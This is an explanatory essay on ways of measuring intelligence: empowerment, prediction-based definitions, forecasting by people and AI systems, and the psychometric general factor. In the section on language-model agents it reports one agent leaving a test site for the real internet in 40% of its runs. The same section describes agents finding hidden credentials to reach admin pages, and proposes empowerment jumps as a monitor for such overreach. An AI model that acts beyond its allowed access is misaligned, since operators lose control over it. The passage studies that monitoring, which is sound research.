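If the robot picked among the 25 sequences at random on the open floor, the mutual information would be 3.54 bits rather than 3.70, because five of the sequences lead back to the starting cell and only one leads to each of the four farthest cells. To reach 3.70 bits, the robot has to favour the sequences that lead to rarely reached cells until all 13 cells are equally likely.

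### Why uncontrollable noise adds nothing

Suppose the room also has a lamp that is on or off at random at each step, and the robot's sensor reports the lamp as well as the cell. After two steps there are 26 possible readings instead of 13, and if they are equally likely, their entropy is 4.70 bits. But because the robot's actions don't affect the lamp, someone who knew its sequence of actions would still have 1 bit of uncertainty about the reading. The mutual information is therefore 4.70 − 1 = 3.70 bits, as before. The path entropy from the previous section rises by 2 bits, because it includes the lamp's state at both steps.

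The difference is greatest if the floor is ice and the robot slides to one of the 13 cells at random, whatever it does. The entropy of its final position is still 3.70 bits, but its empowerment is 0. Partial control gives an intermediate value. If the two buttons in the earlier example work only nine times in ten, knowing which one the agent pressed leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the agent's empowerment is 0.53 bits.

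*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) includes a grid with icy cells, where empowerment is low, and contrasts empowerment with curiosity. Agents that seek novelty can get stuck watching random events that they can neither learn from nor influence, such as noise on a television screen. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. An agent that maximises empowerment has no reason to watch the television unless it can affect what is shown, for example by changing the channel.

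Under this definition the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance, so it cannot correct its course when noise makes it slip. Salge and colleagues call this the open-loop version. They cite work in which allowing feedback increased an agent's empowerment, though they expect feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. That may be true of simple grids, but leaving out feedback is awkward in a measure of intelligence, because responding to what has just happened is a large part of what intelligent agents do.

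### Boxes, mazes and a pole

Klyubin and colleagues first computed empowerment in grids like the one above. With five steps on an open floor, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. They then added a box. If the agent couldn't move it, the box blocked some routes, and empowerment nearby fell to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 cells. If the agent could push it, empowerment nearby rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. An agent maximising empowerment would therefore go to the pushable box and avoid the fixed one, although the formula has no term for boxes. If the sensor did not detect where the pushable box was, empowerment no longer rose near it.

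In a maze of 100 cells, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells that were a short walk from everywhere else. Klyubin and colleagues also explain how to include a predator. A dead agent's empowerment is 0 because all its actions have the same effect, which gives a living agent a reason to avoid being eaten.

These maps show good places to be, but they don't show an agent doing anything difficult. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) gave an agent a harder task in *Keep Your Options Open*, using a cart and pole. The agent could push the cart left or right with a fixed force. At each step it chose the push that would lead to the state with the higher ten-step empowerment, measured by how much it could influence the angle of the pole. The agent balanced the pole upright without being told to.

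A pole that has tilted too far will fall whatever the agent does, so the agent's empowerment drops to 0. When the pole is near upright, the agent can still send it either way. Empowerment was highest, by 0.07 bits, when the pole was leaning but swinging back towards the vertical, but the agent had no way to get into that state and stay there.

The occupancy agent in the previous section swung its pole from side to side because it gains from using its freedom. An empowerment agent gains from having freedom, even if it doesn't use it, so it may hold quite still. Both behaviours depend on a limit in the physics or the rules. If the cart could lift a fallen pole, for example, the agent would lose much less when the pole fell.

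As in the 2013 simulations, the effect of every push was calculated from the equations of motion, so the experiment shows only that empowerment is a good guide for an agent that already knows what its actions do.

### Approximations

The computation needed for an exact calculation grows quickly with the number of steps. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost 10 million of ten. In a deterministic world, you only need to find which end states are reachable, but with noise, you need the probability of every outcome after every sequence. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts by making all the sequences equally likely. It then raises the probability of sequences whose outcomes differ most from the average, lowers the rest, and repeats this until the result hardly changes.

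Continuous quantities add another difficulty. For the pole, Klyubin and colleagues divided the angle into 101 intervals and ran all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes from 625 slightly different starting points. They had to choose the number of intervals, which sets how finely the agent can sense the angle, and a finer sensor can raise the agent's empowerment.

In *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search*, Salge, Guckelsberger and colleagues adapt tree search from game-playing programs to compute empowerment in video games. The search uses most of its simulated moves on branches that look promising, instead of following every branch to the end. Other researchers train neural networks on recorded behaviour to estimate a lower bound on the mutual information. This works even when nobody can list the possible states, as with agents that read and write text.

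### Little Alchemy

People seem to seek empowerment too, at least in the game *Little Alchemy 2*. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, and 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce something. Some elements lead to many more than others: a human, made from life and clay, leads to 83 further elements, while an alien, made from life and space, leads only to a UFO.

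In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 4 million attempts by 29,493 players to combine elements. They defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it could help to make. This measure is simpler than channel capacity and counts only the results of a single combination. Players could not know these numbers, so the researchers approximated their intuitions with neural networks, trained on part of the game to predict what the other combinations would produce.

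Brändle and colleagues then compared each combination that a player chose with a random one that the player could have tried. Empowerment predicted the choices with a regression weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had rarely used. The tendency to reuse recent elements had a much larger weight, 1.76, partly because the game leaves failed elements in the play area. Empowerment still predicted choices when they included this tendency. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making an empowering element.

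Players who just wanted their combinations to work would also appear to seek empowerment, because a combination that produces nothing can't be empowering. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the weight of empowerment was 0.08. They calculated empowerment differently for this test, so the two weights aren't strictly comparable, but the wish to succeed probably explains much of the larger one.

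A follow-up experiment is more informative about intelligence because two groups had the same futures available, but one couldn't tell which choices led to them and so couldn't seek them out. In *Tiny Alchemy*, a smaller version of the game, 97 people again preferred empowering combinations, with a weight of 0.30. Another 98 people played *Tiny Pixels*, which has the same combination rules but scrambled pictures and meaningless names such as "Flut" and "Nank". Their preference disappeared (the weight was −0.05), and they discovered 28 elements on average, compared with 89 in *Tiny Alchemy*.

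The study is evidence that people have a drive towards empowerment. Brändle and colleagues did not test whether players with a stronger drive were more intelligent. A program that chose by the true empowerment values found more elements than people did, but it had access to the full list of combinations.

### Language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) compares agents' empowerment with their performance. The agents were language models that read a text description of a situation and chose the next action, such as clicking on a link. If empowerment tracked general ability, researchers could compare agents without designing and scoring a large set of tasks.

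Song and colleagues changed the definition by measuring the information between an agent's actions and later states under the policy the agent actually followed, without maximizing over action distributions. They called this effective empowerment. For each action, they drew a later state at random, with states soon after the action more likely than distant ones, and averaged over the states the agent visited.

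Empowerment is difficult to estimate from text because the same state can have many descriptions, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". Song and colleagues' method first turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then learns to score how well a later observation fits the present one, with and without the agent's action as an input. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action affects later observations. In two small puzzles where they could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values.

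In these two puzzles, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, effective empowerment rose and fell with the agents' average reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. The agents had the same actions available in both conditions, so the drop reflects how they chose among them.

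Empowerment tracked reward less consistently in more realistic settings. Song and colleagues compared four models on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, but there was no clear relation on the fourth, a shop, where agents had to reason about prices as well as find pages. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was 0.39, which was still higher than the correlations for simple measures of how varied the agents' behaviour was (−0.04 to 0.16).

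Three sizes of one model took τ-bench, a test of customer service. In the airline tasks, larger models had more effective empowerment and earned more reward, but with only three models, the rankings by empowerment and reward would match by chance one time in six. In the retail tasks, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had more effective empowerment. They invented invalid commands and got many different error messages back, which the method counted as influence. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, one model scored well on empowerment but badly on the tasks, and left the test site for the real internet in 40% of its runs.

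In another experiment, the agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. Average empowerment was 0.268 bits for typing valid details and −0.094 bits for typing invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure shows how rough the estimates are. Song and colleagues suggest using jumps in empowerment to notice when an agent gains access to more than its operators intended. That use seems promising, and it doesn't require empowerment to measure intelligence, since logging in gives the agent more power without making it more intelligent.

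Effective empowerment also depends on goals more than it seems to. Like the entropy of an agent's actions, it is 0 for an agent that always makes its single best move. Song and colleagues avoided this by giving their agents many different goals, so that they acted differently in the same state. Their method does not use the goals or the rewards, but the choice of goals affects the variety of behaviour it measures.

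### The prisoner and the fool

By the opening section's test, empowerment is a property of the situation, because it stays the same when one agent takes another's place. In the grid, any agent standing in the corner has 2.58 bits. A brilliant engineer loses empowerment when she goes to prison, though her mind hasn't changed, and an unintelligent person gains it by climbing into an excavator.

The quality of an agent's decisions cannot affect its empowerment, because the maximum in the definition replaces those decisions with the best possible ones. Klyubin and colleagues make the same point when they describe removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is its body. They also used empowerment to design bodies. In one simulation, they evolved sensors for an agent near the source of a signal, without improving its ability to think. Up to 11 cells from the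 source, the best sensors were compact clusters of detectors. From 12 cells outwards, they were arcs that could detect only the direction of the source.

One reply is to average empowerment over many states. Salge and colleagues define average empowerment as Σ p(r)E(r), where E(r) is the agent's empowerment in state r and p(r) is the probability of that state. Time in prison then hardly affects the engineer's average, because prison is only one of many situations the engineer might be in. But if the researcher sets the probabilities, every mind in the same body still has the same average. If the probabilities come from the agent's own life, skill does affect the average, since a clever agent will end up less often in states with few options. But so do prison, inherited money and luck. Averaging also doesn't remove the empowerment the fool gets from the excavator if he takes it everywhere.

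A better reply is to count only the futures that the agent knows how to reach. Suppose two rooms each have the coin and two buttons from the earlier example, but the buttons in one room are wired the opposite way. An agent that knows which room it is in has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that can't tell the rooms apart, and is equally likely to be in either, gets heads half the time whichever button it presses, so its empowerment is 0. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that empowerment calculated without knowledge of the state is never greater than the average empowerment calculated with it.

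The knowledge has to be true. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which a poor model of the world can distort. Someone who wrongly believes that he can fly would overestimate his options, so a measure of intelligence would have to count the differences that the agent's knowledge actually enables it to make, not those it believes it can make. The players of *Tiny Pixels* had as many options as those of *Tiny Alchemy*, but by this standard they had far fewer.

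Combining the replies gives a more plausible measure. Researchers could put different agents in the same body and the same range of situations, then compare how much each could reliably bring about with what it knew. This would exclude differences caused by the prison or the excavator, and leave a measure of how well an agent understands the effects of its actions. It would still not show how quickly the agent acquired that understanding. *From Curiosity to Competence* notes that agents which maximise empowerment often assume a fixed model of the world, and neglect how exploration might change that model.

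### Control per joule

The remaining reply is to accept that empowerment describes the connection between an agent and its surroundings, and to use it to measure that connection. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) come close to this. They define empowerment per joule, which compares the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors with the energy the agent is expected to use over a fixed time horizon. They say their numbers depend on the benchmark and are not a universal score for intelligence.

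They report recognition separately, as the number of new bits about its environment that an agent stores per joule. The fool's excavator would affect his score for control, but not what he had learned. For both scores, researchers have to state which energy they count. Takahashi and Hayashi prove that if a system receives blank memory without having to spend energy preparing it, the system can in principle store information while giving off arbitrarily little heat. Its efficiency would then have no upper limit, because the energy used to prepare the memory would not be counted.

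Dividing empowerment by energy helps compare two robots on the same task, but it doesn't make empowerment a better measure of intelligence. A device that can only flip a light switch, using a hundredth of a joule, would have 1 bit of empowerment and 100 bits per joule. The robot on the open floor would have 1.85 bits per joule if it used 2 joules for its two steps.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, argues that control is necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, because a system can have large effects on the world and still be short-sighted or destroy itself. He would measure intelligence by how much information a system's internal state holds about future events that matter for its survival or goals, beyond what its recent observations already contain. By this measure, the engineer keeps her intelligence in prison, as long as the events that count include some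 outside her cell.

His only demonstration is a toy calculation with three learners. Each sees two bits, one that determines the right action and one that is irrelevant. The first learner stores the relevant bit, the second memorises both, and the third stores the irrelevant bit. The first two each have 1 bit of useful information and make no mistakes in training, but the second uses 50% more energy. Across 1,000 environments with varying amounts of irrelevant information, the first scores 1.00 for how widely it succeeds and the second scores 0.54. The third stores as much information as the first but scores 0 on both usefulness and success.

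Djordjevic distinguishes this breadth of success from efficiency, which he defines as useful information gained per unit of energy dissipated. A trained system that has stopped learning has an efficiency of 0 but may still be highly capable. He also accepts that physics can't determine which events matter, so someone has to specify what counts as survival or success, a requirement that Klyubin and colleagues had designed empowerment to avoid.

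## Intelligence as prediction and foresight

Djordjevic's measure depends on how much a system knows about future events, whether or not it can change them. Other researchers go further and argue that intelligence is prediction. The idea goes back at least to the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who founded a research group at Google, gives the fullest recent version in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), a book available online from the think tank Antikythera.

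### A definition that includes bacteria

Agüera y Arcas defines intelligence as "the ability to model, predict, and influence one's future". He defines life as a state of matter that computes and that persists by constructing itself through growth, healing or reproduction. He argues that anything that must keep building itself in a changing environment must predict and influence that environment. He concludes that every living organism is intelligent to some degree, because it has done this well enough to survive.

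This includes bacteria. In *Survival*, the chapter about them, he points out that a cell has to let matter in through its membrane and that different substances affect the cell differently, so every input is also a kind of sensor. Some inputs have evolved mainly to carry information, such as receptors that can "taste" a molecule without taking it in.

The inference from survival to prediction is plausible for a bacterium that swims towards sugar, but less so for a dormant spore, which may last for decades mostly because of its tough coat. Agüera y Arcas says he did not design his definitions to settle individual cases, such as whether viruses are alive or chatbots intelligent. That is reasonable for a theory of how life and intelligence arise. But comparing two agents also requires a scale, and the definition lists three abilities without a rule for weighing them.

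### The argument from the next word

Much of his case rests on language models. In 2015 his team began building next-word prediction for Gboard, the keyboard on Android phones. As Agüera y Arcas recalls, everyone expected such models to stay mediocre, because predicting text properly seemed to require general intelligence. One of his examples is the unfinished sentence "In stacked pennies, the height of Mount Kilimanjaro is". To complete it, a predictor needs to know the mountain's height (5,895 metres) and the thickness of a US penny (1.52 millimetres), then divide to get about 3.9 million. Another example is about Jen, who hasn't gone outside for days since her dog died, and it stops just before revealing what her friends decided to do. A good ending depends on what the friends think Jen is feeling.

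Agüera y Arcas then extends the argument to written tests, which anyone can rewrite as a set of unfinished sentences with, say, five possible endings each. A predictor assigns a probability to each ending and picks the likeliest, so its score can range from 20%, which is chance, to 100%. Intelligence tests, law exams and coding tests all fit this format. Predicting the next word includes every task that a person can do at a keyboard, even though it looks like one narrow task. He accepts that "at a keyboard" is an enormous caveat, since it excludes tasks such as walking the dog and folding laundry.

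In 2021 Google researchers trained LaMDA, a next-word predictor that was very large for its time, on text from the internet. It passed many aptitude tests and could hold an interesting conversation, although most researchers, including Agüera y Arcas, had believed that these abilities would require something extra in the code. He proposes that intelligence is the same thing as prediction, rather than a side effect of predicting well, but he thinks the theory is still incomplete. In an interview with Poggio Lab, he compared the present state of AI to the age of steam engines before Boltzmann, when engineers could build the machines but had not worked out the fundamental physics.

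The argument shows that a perfect predictor of text would need a great many abilities, but it shows less about imperfect ones. Most words are easy to predict, and a program that only counts which words follow which can complete "Humpty", so a model's average accuracy can rise without any gain on the hard sentences. What somebody would write can also differ from the right answer. In a record of a weak chess player's game, the best prediction of the next move is often a bad move. A model may well be able to find the better move too, but predicting the record doesn't require it to play that move.

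Showing that prediction and intelligence are equivalent would also require showing that every intelligent act is a prediction. Chen describes a student taking a test as predicting the correct answer, and one could likewise describe a chess player as predicting the best move. Used this broadly, "prediction" covers any answer to any question, including questions about the past, and the definition no longer connects intelligence to the future.

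### Predicting and benefiting

Chen mainly objects that defining intelligence as prediction leaves out what people do with their predictions. If two people both expect rain and only one takes an umbrella, they would still be equally intelligent under this definition. A student walking to school may predict that she will be late, but the prediction alone does not explain why she starts to run. Weather-forecasting systems would also count as intelligent, which most people would deny.

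In January 2026 Chen therefore proposed that intelligence is "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". The benefit has to come from the prediction, so lucky gains don't count. In one of Chen's examples, two people foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less olive oil until the price drops. The other reserves olive presses while they are cheap and makes a fortune by renting them out at harvest time. Both made the same prediction, but Chen considers the second person more intelligent because that person has more "gainability", which Chen divides into thinking of possible actions and judging how good their results would be.

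More accurate forecasts do not always bring more benefit, even when nobody is lazy or unimaginative. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as the mean of (o − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

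Suppose the chance of rain is 25% every day, carrying an umbrella causes 1 unit of nuisance, and getting soaked causes 5. The umbrella is then worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. One forecaster always says 5% and another always says 45%. Both are off by 20 percentage points, and over many days both have an average Brier score of 0.2275. But the one who says 5% never takes an umbrella and suffers 1.25 units of nuisance a day on average, while the one who says 45% always takes it and suffers 1. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives a related warning that an overconfident forecaster can be good at separating events that will happen from those that won't, and score well, while its probabilities are too extreme to use in weighing consequences.

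So Chen is right that a score for accuracy misses something. But adding benefit to the definition brings back familiar problems, because benefit depends on a person's situation and wishes as well as on intelligence, much as empowerment depends on whether an engineer is in prison. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home may like rain. The woman who rented out the presses needed money to reserve them, and an equally shrewd person without savings would have gained nothing.

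To address this, Chen proposes testing agents in simulated worlds where they all have the same information and the same goal. To evaluate a laundry robot, for example, researchers could ask it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, which tests its predictions, and then check how wet the clothes are at the end, which tests its gainability. This resolves most of the difficulty, but it produces two scores, and Chen has no formula for combining them. Chen also says that a person who predicts poorly but thinks of many possible actions would still be highly intelligent, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction. On Carnap's criteria, Chen concedes that the definition is less simple than prediction alone but thinks the better fit justifies the added complexity.

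Chen also concludes from this definition that the AI agents now in commercial use are not intelligent. They mostly make what Chen calls reactive predictions, which are quick responses to an input, like jumping out of the way of a truck. Chen thinks they have no concept of their own benefit and lack spontaneous prediction, which is simulating the results of possible actions without being prompted. This conclusion seems too quick for agents that plan their way through a website towards a goal. Chen could reply that the goal belongs to the user, but Chen also counts working for one's family's benefit as intelligent, as long as one values it. The dispute therefore depends on whether a program values anything, which is harder to test than whether it predicts.

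### An almanac, a thermostat and a dark room

An almanac can list the eclipses of the next hundred years more accurately than almost any person could. A definition that required only accurate prediction would therefore rank the almanac as more intelligent than its readers. Agüera y Arcas's definition excludes the almanac because it does nothing to influence its own future, and Chen's excludes it because it gains nothing. But the main reason an almanac isn't intelligent seems to be that it contains only the predictions somebody printed in it and cannot make new ones.

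If the definitions exclude the almanac because it is passive, they also exclude a passive computer program that can work out eclipses for any planet and moon. An astronomer who becomes paralysed and can't communicate would also seem to lose her intelligence, even if she still does the calculations in her head. If she keeps the ability and has only lost the means to use it, then the program might also have the ability and lack only a robot to act with.

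A thermostat poses the reverse difficulty, because it influences its own future without predicting it. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the device was not a success, but that the work led Wiener to understand purpose as negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its current state and a goal. A thermostat set to 20 degrees does this when it turns on the heating at 18. It reacts only to the present temperature, so any definition that requires prediction excludes it.

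Some thermostats can learn that a house takes two hours to warm up and start the heating at five so that the rooms reach 20 degrees by seven. Such a thermostat models, predicts and influences its future, so it would seem to be slightly intelligent by Agüera y Arcas's definition. He could easily accept this, since he already counts bacteria as intelligent. Chen would probably exclude the thermostat because it doesn't judge for itself whether a warm house is good. Chen warns that without this requirement we might have to call viruses, bacteria and plants intelligent. Chen treats that conclusion as a reason to reject a definition, while Agüera y Arcas argues for much the same conclusion.

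The third case comes from predictive processing, a theory that Chen associates mainly with the philosopher Jakob Hohwy. It holds that the brain's most important function is to predict what is happening around it and to keep its prediction errors small. An agent that wanted only to avoid errors could have the opposite of the noisy TV problem. It could walk into a dark, silent room and stay there, because its prediction of darkness would always be right.

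*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related concerns: whether the theory has any real content when its supporters apply it very generally, whether it can specify which surroundings an organism will seek out if not the dark room, and whether it can then explain why organisms explore and why they exploit what they have found. A common reply is that an animal's body also makes predictions, such as that it will have eaten recently. In the dark room the animal gets hungry, the prediction fails, and the error drives it out to look for food. This may be correct as biology, but "predicting" that one will have eaten then means little more than needing to eat. The animal's needs explain its behaviour, and the theory has to add them to prediction.

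Read literally, Agüera y Arcas's definition counts the agent in the dark room as intelligent, because the agent chose a future, brought it about and predicted it correctly. Only his link between intelligence and survival could exclude the agent, and that link would not do so if someone brought the agent food. Chen's definition excludes the agent unless it likes the dark, in which case staying there is a sensible decision.

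Counting the bits of uncertainty that predictions remove, instead of counting errors, would exclude the dark room without mentioning benefit. In the room, the next observation has an entropy of 0 bits, so predictions have no uncertainty to remove. On a busy street, the next observation might have 3 bits of entropy, and an agent whose predictions reduced this to 1 bit would score 2. But this measure no longer excludes the almanac, and agents in unpredictable places can score higher than agents in quiet ones. Researchers would again have to put all the agents in the same surroundings before comparing them.

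Chen also uses the fable of the crow that drops pebbles into a pitcher until it can reach the water. The crow seems intelligent because it appears to have foreseen that the water would rise. But a crow that had learned from earlier rewards to drop pebbles would behave the same way. To show that a crow has foresight, an experimenter would need a situation in which past rewards favour one action and a correct prediction favours another. Chen leaves open whether the definition can apply to animals, because that depends on finding out how they predict.

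### Patience in people

If intelligence involves benefiting from the future, more intelligent people should perhaps be more willing to wait for larger rewards. Psychologists study this willingness by measuring delay discounting, which *Four converging measures of temporal discounting and their relationships with intelligence* (Basile and Toplak, 2015) describes as the tendency to devalue rewards that are distant in time.

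*Episodic future thinking predicts differences in delay discounting* used a typical task, in which participants made 70 choices between 100 yuan after a delay of 7 to 120 days and a smaller amount immediately. The choices show what immediate amount a person values as much as the delayed 100 yuan. Many researchers fit the formula V = A/(1 + kD) to such choices, where V is the present value of an amount A after a delay of D days, and k measures how steeply the person discounts. Someone who values 100 yuan in 30 days at 50 yuan today has a k of 0.033, while someone who values it at 90 yuan has a k of 0.0037.

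The main evidence is Shamosh and Gray's (2008) meta-analysis of 24 studies. According to the review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, they found a mean correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and discounting, so more intelligent people tended to be more patient. The correlation did not depend on the type of discounting measure or the kind of intelligence tested, but it was weaker in studies where chance determined whether participants received a real reward. In an older study, children could get a better candy by waiting, and the correlation between intelligence and self-control was of similar size, at 0.29.

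Poverty might explain some of this, because people who are short of money have good reasons to take it now. *Association of cognition with temporal discounting in community based older persons* reports that, among roughly 385 older people without dementia, those with lower cognitive function discounted more steeply, even after adjustment for age, sex, education, income and chronic illness.

Still, a correlation of −0.23 means that intelligence and discounting share only about 5% of their variance. Discounting also differs from foresight. Two people may be equally certain that the 100 yuan will arrive, but the one with rent due tomorrow may take a smaller sum today. Basile and Toplak, who tested 99 students, tried to separate poor choices from preferences by scoring only the items on which waiting paid better than simple interest, but this scoring doesn't show whether a student needed the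 money. The meta-analysis supports a weak link between intelligence and caring about later rewards, but it doesn't show how well intelligent people predict.

### People who forecast well

Forecasting tournaments test prediction more directly. Participants give probabilities for events such as elections, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which the best participants, called superforecasters, could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

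The skill also seems to carry over between subjects. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts in these subjects. This suggests that general forecasting skill can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, though 38 questions may be too few to detect a modest difference between the groups.

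Chen cites Dawson's *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025) and an argument by Gamez as evidence that predictive ability correlates with IQ. Gamez notes that many intelligence tests involve continuing a sequence of numbers or shapes, as in Raven's matrices, a puzzle test of reasoning with unfamiliar material. People who predict well should therefore get higher scores. The link may be weaker than this argument suggests. The missing shape in a matrix is not a future event, and test takers don't have to collect evidence, judge how reliable it is or say how sure they are, so someone could excel at matrices but still forecast elections carelessly.

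### AI forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at forecasting. For 2024, *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public on ForecastBench, a test of real-world forecasting. The best language models scored 0.136, or 0.122 if they could see the crowd's forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters outscored bots on the forecasting platform Metaculus in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, by a statistically significant margin in three of them. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027.

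By July 2026, the gap between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench had largely closed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value in that lower range means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about one time in six or seven if the humans and the AI were equally accurate. These results are fairly weak evidence that there is no difference in accuracy. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth.

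Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the claim of parity because the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters then worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on extrapolating from 2024, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

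Good Judgment also suspects models of copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked all the forecasters with enough resolved market questions. As of 11 August, none had reliably beaten the price they were given, and 442 had done worse. This includes the human superforecasters, whose median forecast was one of the two that came closest to clearly beating the price. A forecaster could get a very good score on these questions by repeating the market price, which takes almost no foresight.

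Even when the forecasts are independent, people and AI may reach the same accuracy by different means. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. A person without time for such research has to rely on a sense of how things usually go. Equal Brier scores would therefore not show that the person and the program have the same ability.

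The ability also varies with the kind of prediction. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that ForecastBench gives little information about the distant future, because the questions that have resolved are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a larger gap in conditional questions, which ask how likely one thing is if another happens. About a year before that post, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions. The experts the blog consulted expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

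This weakness matters for any definition that includes influencing the future, because an agent choosing what to do has to predict what each action would cause. An ordinary conditional forecast isn't enough for that. Rain is more likely on days when many people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't cause rain. Real events rarely reveal what an action caused, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

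## Test scores and the general factor

Psychometrics, the part of psychology that measures mental traits, began with test results, whereas empowerment and the predictive definitions begin with an idea of what intelligence is. Psychologists gave many people many different tests, noticed a pattern in the scores and built a measure from it without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, people with good verbal skills also tend to have better memories, solve spatial puzzles better and work faster. It could have turned out differently, since time spent on reading takes time away from arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between a wide range of cognitive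 tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They also cite studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer.

### Four tests

Suppose a thousand people take four tests, of vocabulary, arithmetic, memory and mental rotation, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If each test's scores are rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores with the largest variance, given that the squared weights must add up to 1. Since every pair of tests has the same correlation, each test gets a weight of ½. The variance of the sum is then ¼ × (4 + 12 × 0.5) = 2.5, where 4 is the sum of the tests' variances and 12 counts each of the six pairs twice. The component therefore accounts for 2.5/4, or 62.5%, of the total variance.

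That percentage depends partly on the number of tests. For k tests that all correlate at r, it is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.5 give 54%, and four uncorrelated tests still give 25%.

A single-factor model divides each test score into λg, where g is the general factor and λ is the test's loading on it, and a part that is specific to that test and unrelated to everything else. Two tests then correlate only because both contain g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. In the example, λ² = 0.5, so each loading is about 0.71 and g accounts for half the variance of each test. The principal component accounts for a larger share because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's test performance.

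The choice of tests in a battery matters little, as long as they are the kinds of test that psychologists give. If 20 tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, the average of any ten correlates at 0.91 with the average of the other ten, so people keep roughly the same ranks whichever ten they take. The correlation is even higher for real batteries. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites a finding that general factors from independently built batteries correlate above 0.95. However, the tests that psychologists give may all leave out the same things.

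### Broad abilities and IQ

Some pairs of tests correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on g predict. If vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7 when their loadings predict 0.5, both tests probably draw on a narrower ability as well as g. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model organises such abilities into a three-level hierarchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes it as having g at the top, 16 broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

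The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems such as Raven's matrices, and comprehension-knowledge, which a vocabulary test measures. They also include processing speed, smell, touch, and short-term memory, which psychologists often test by asking people to repeat a string of digits.

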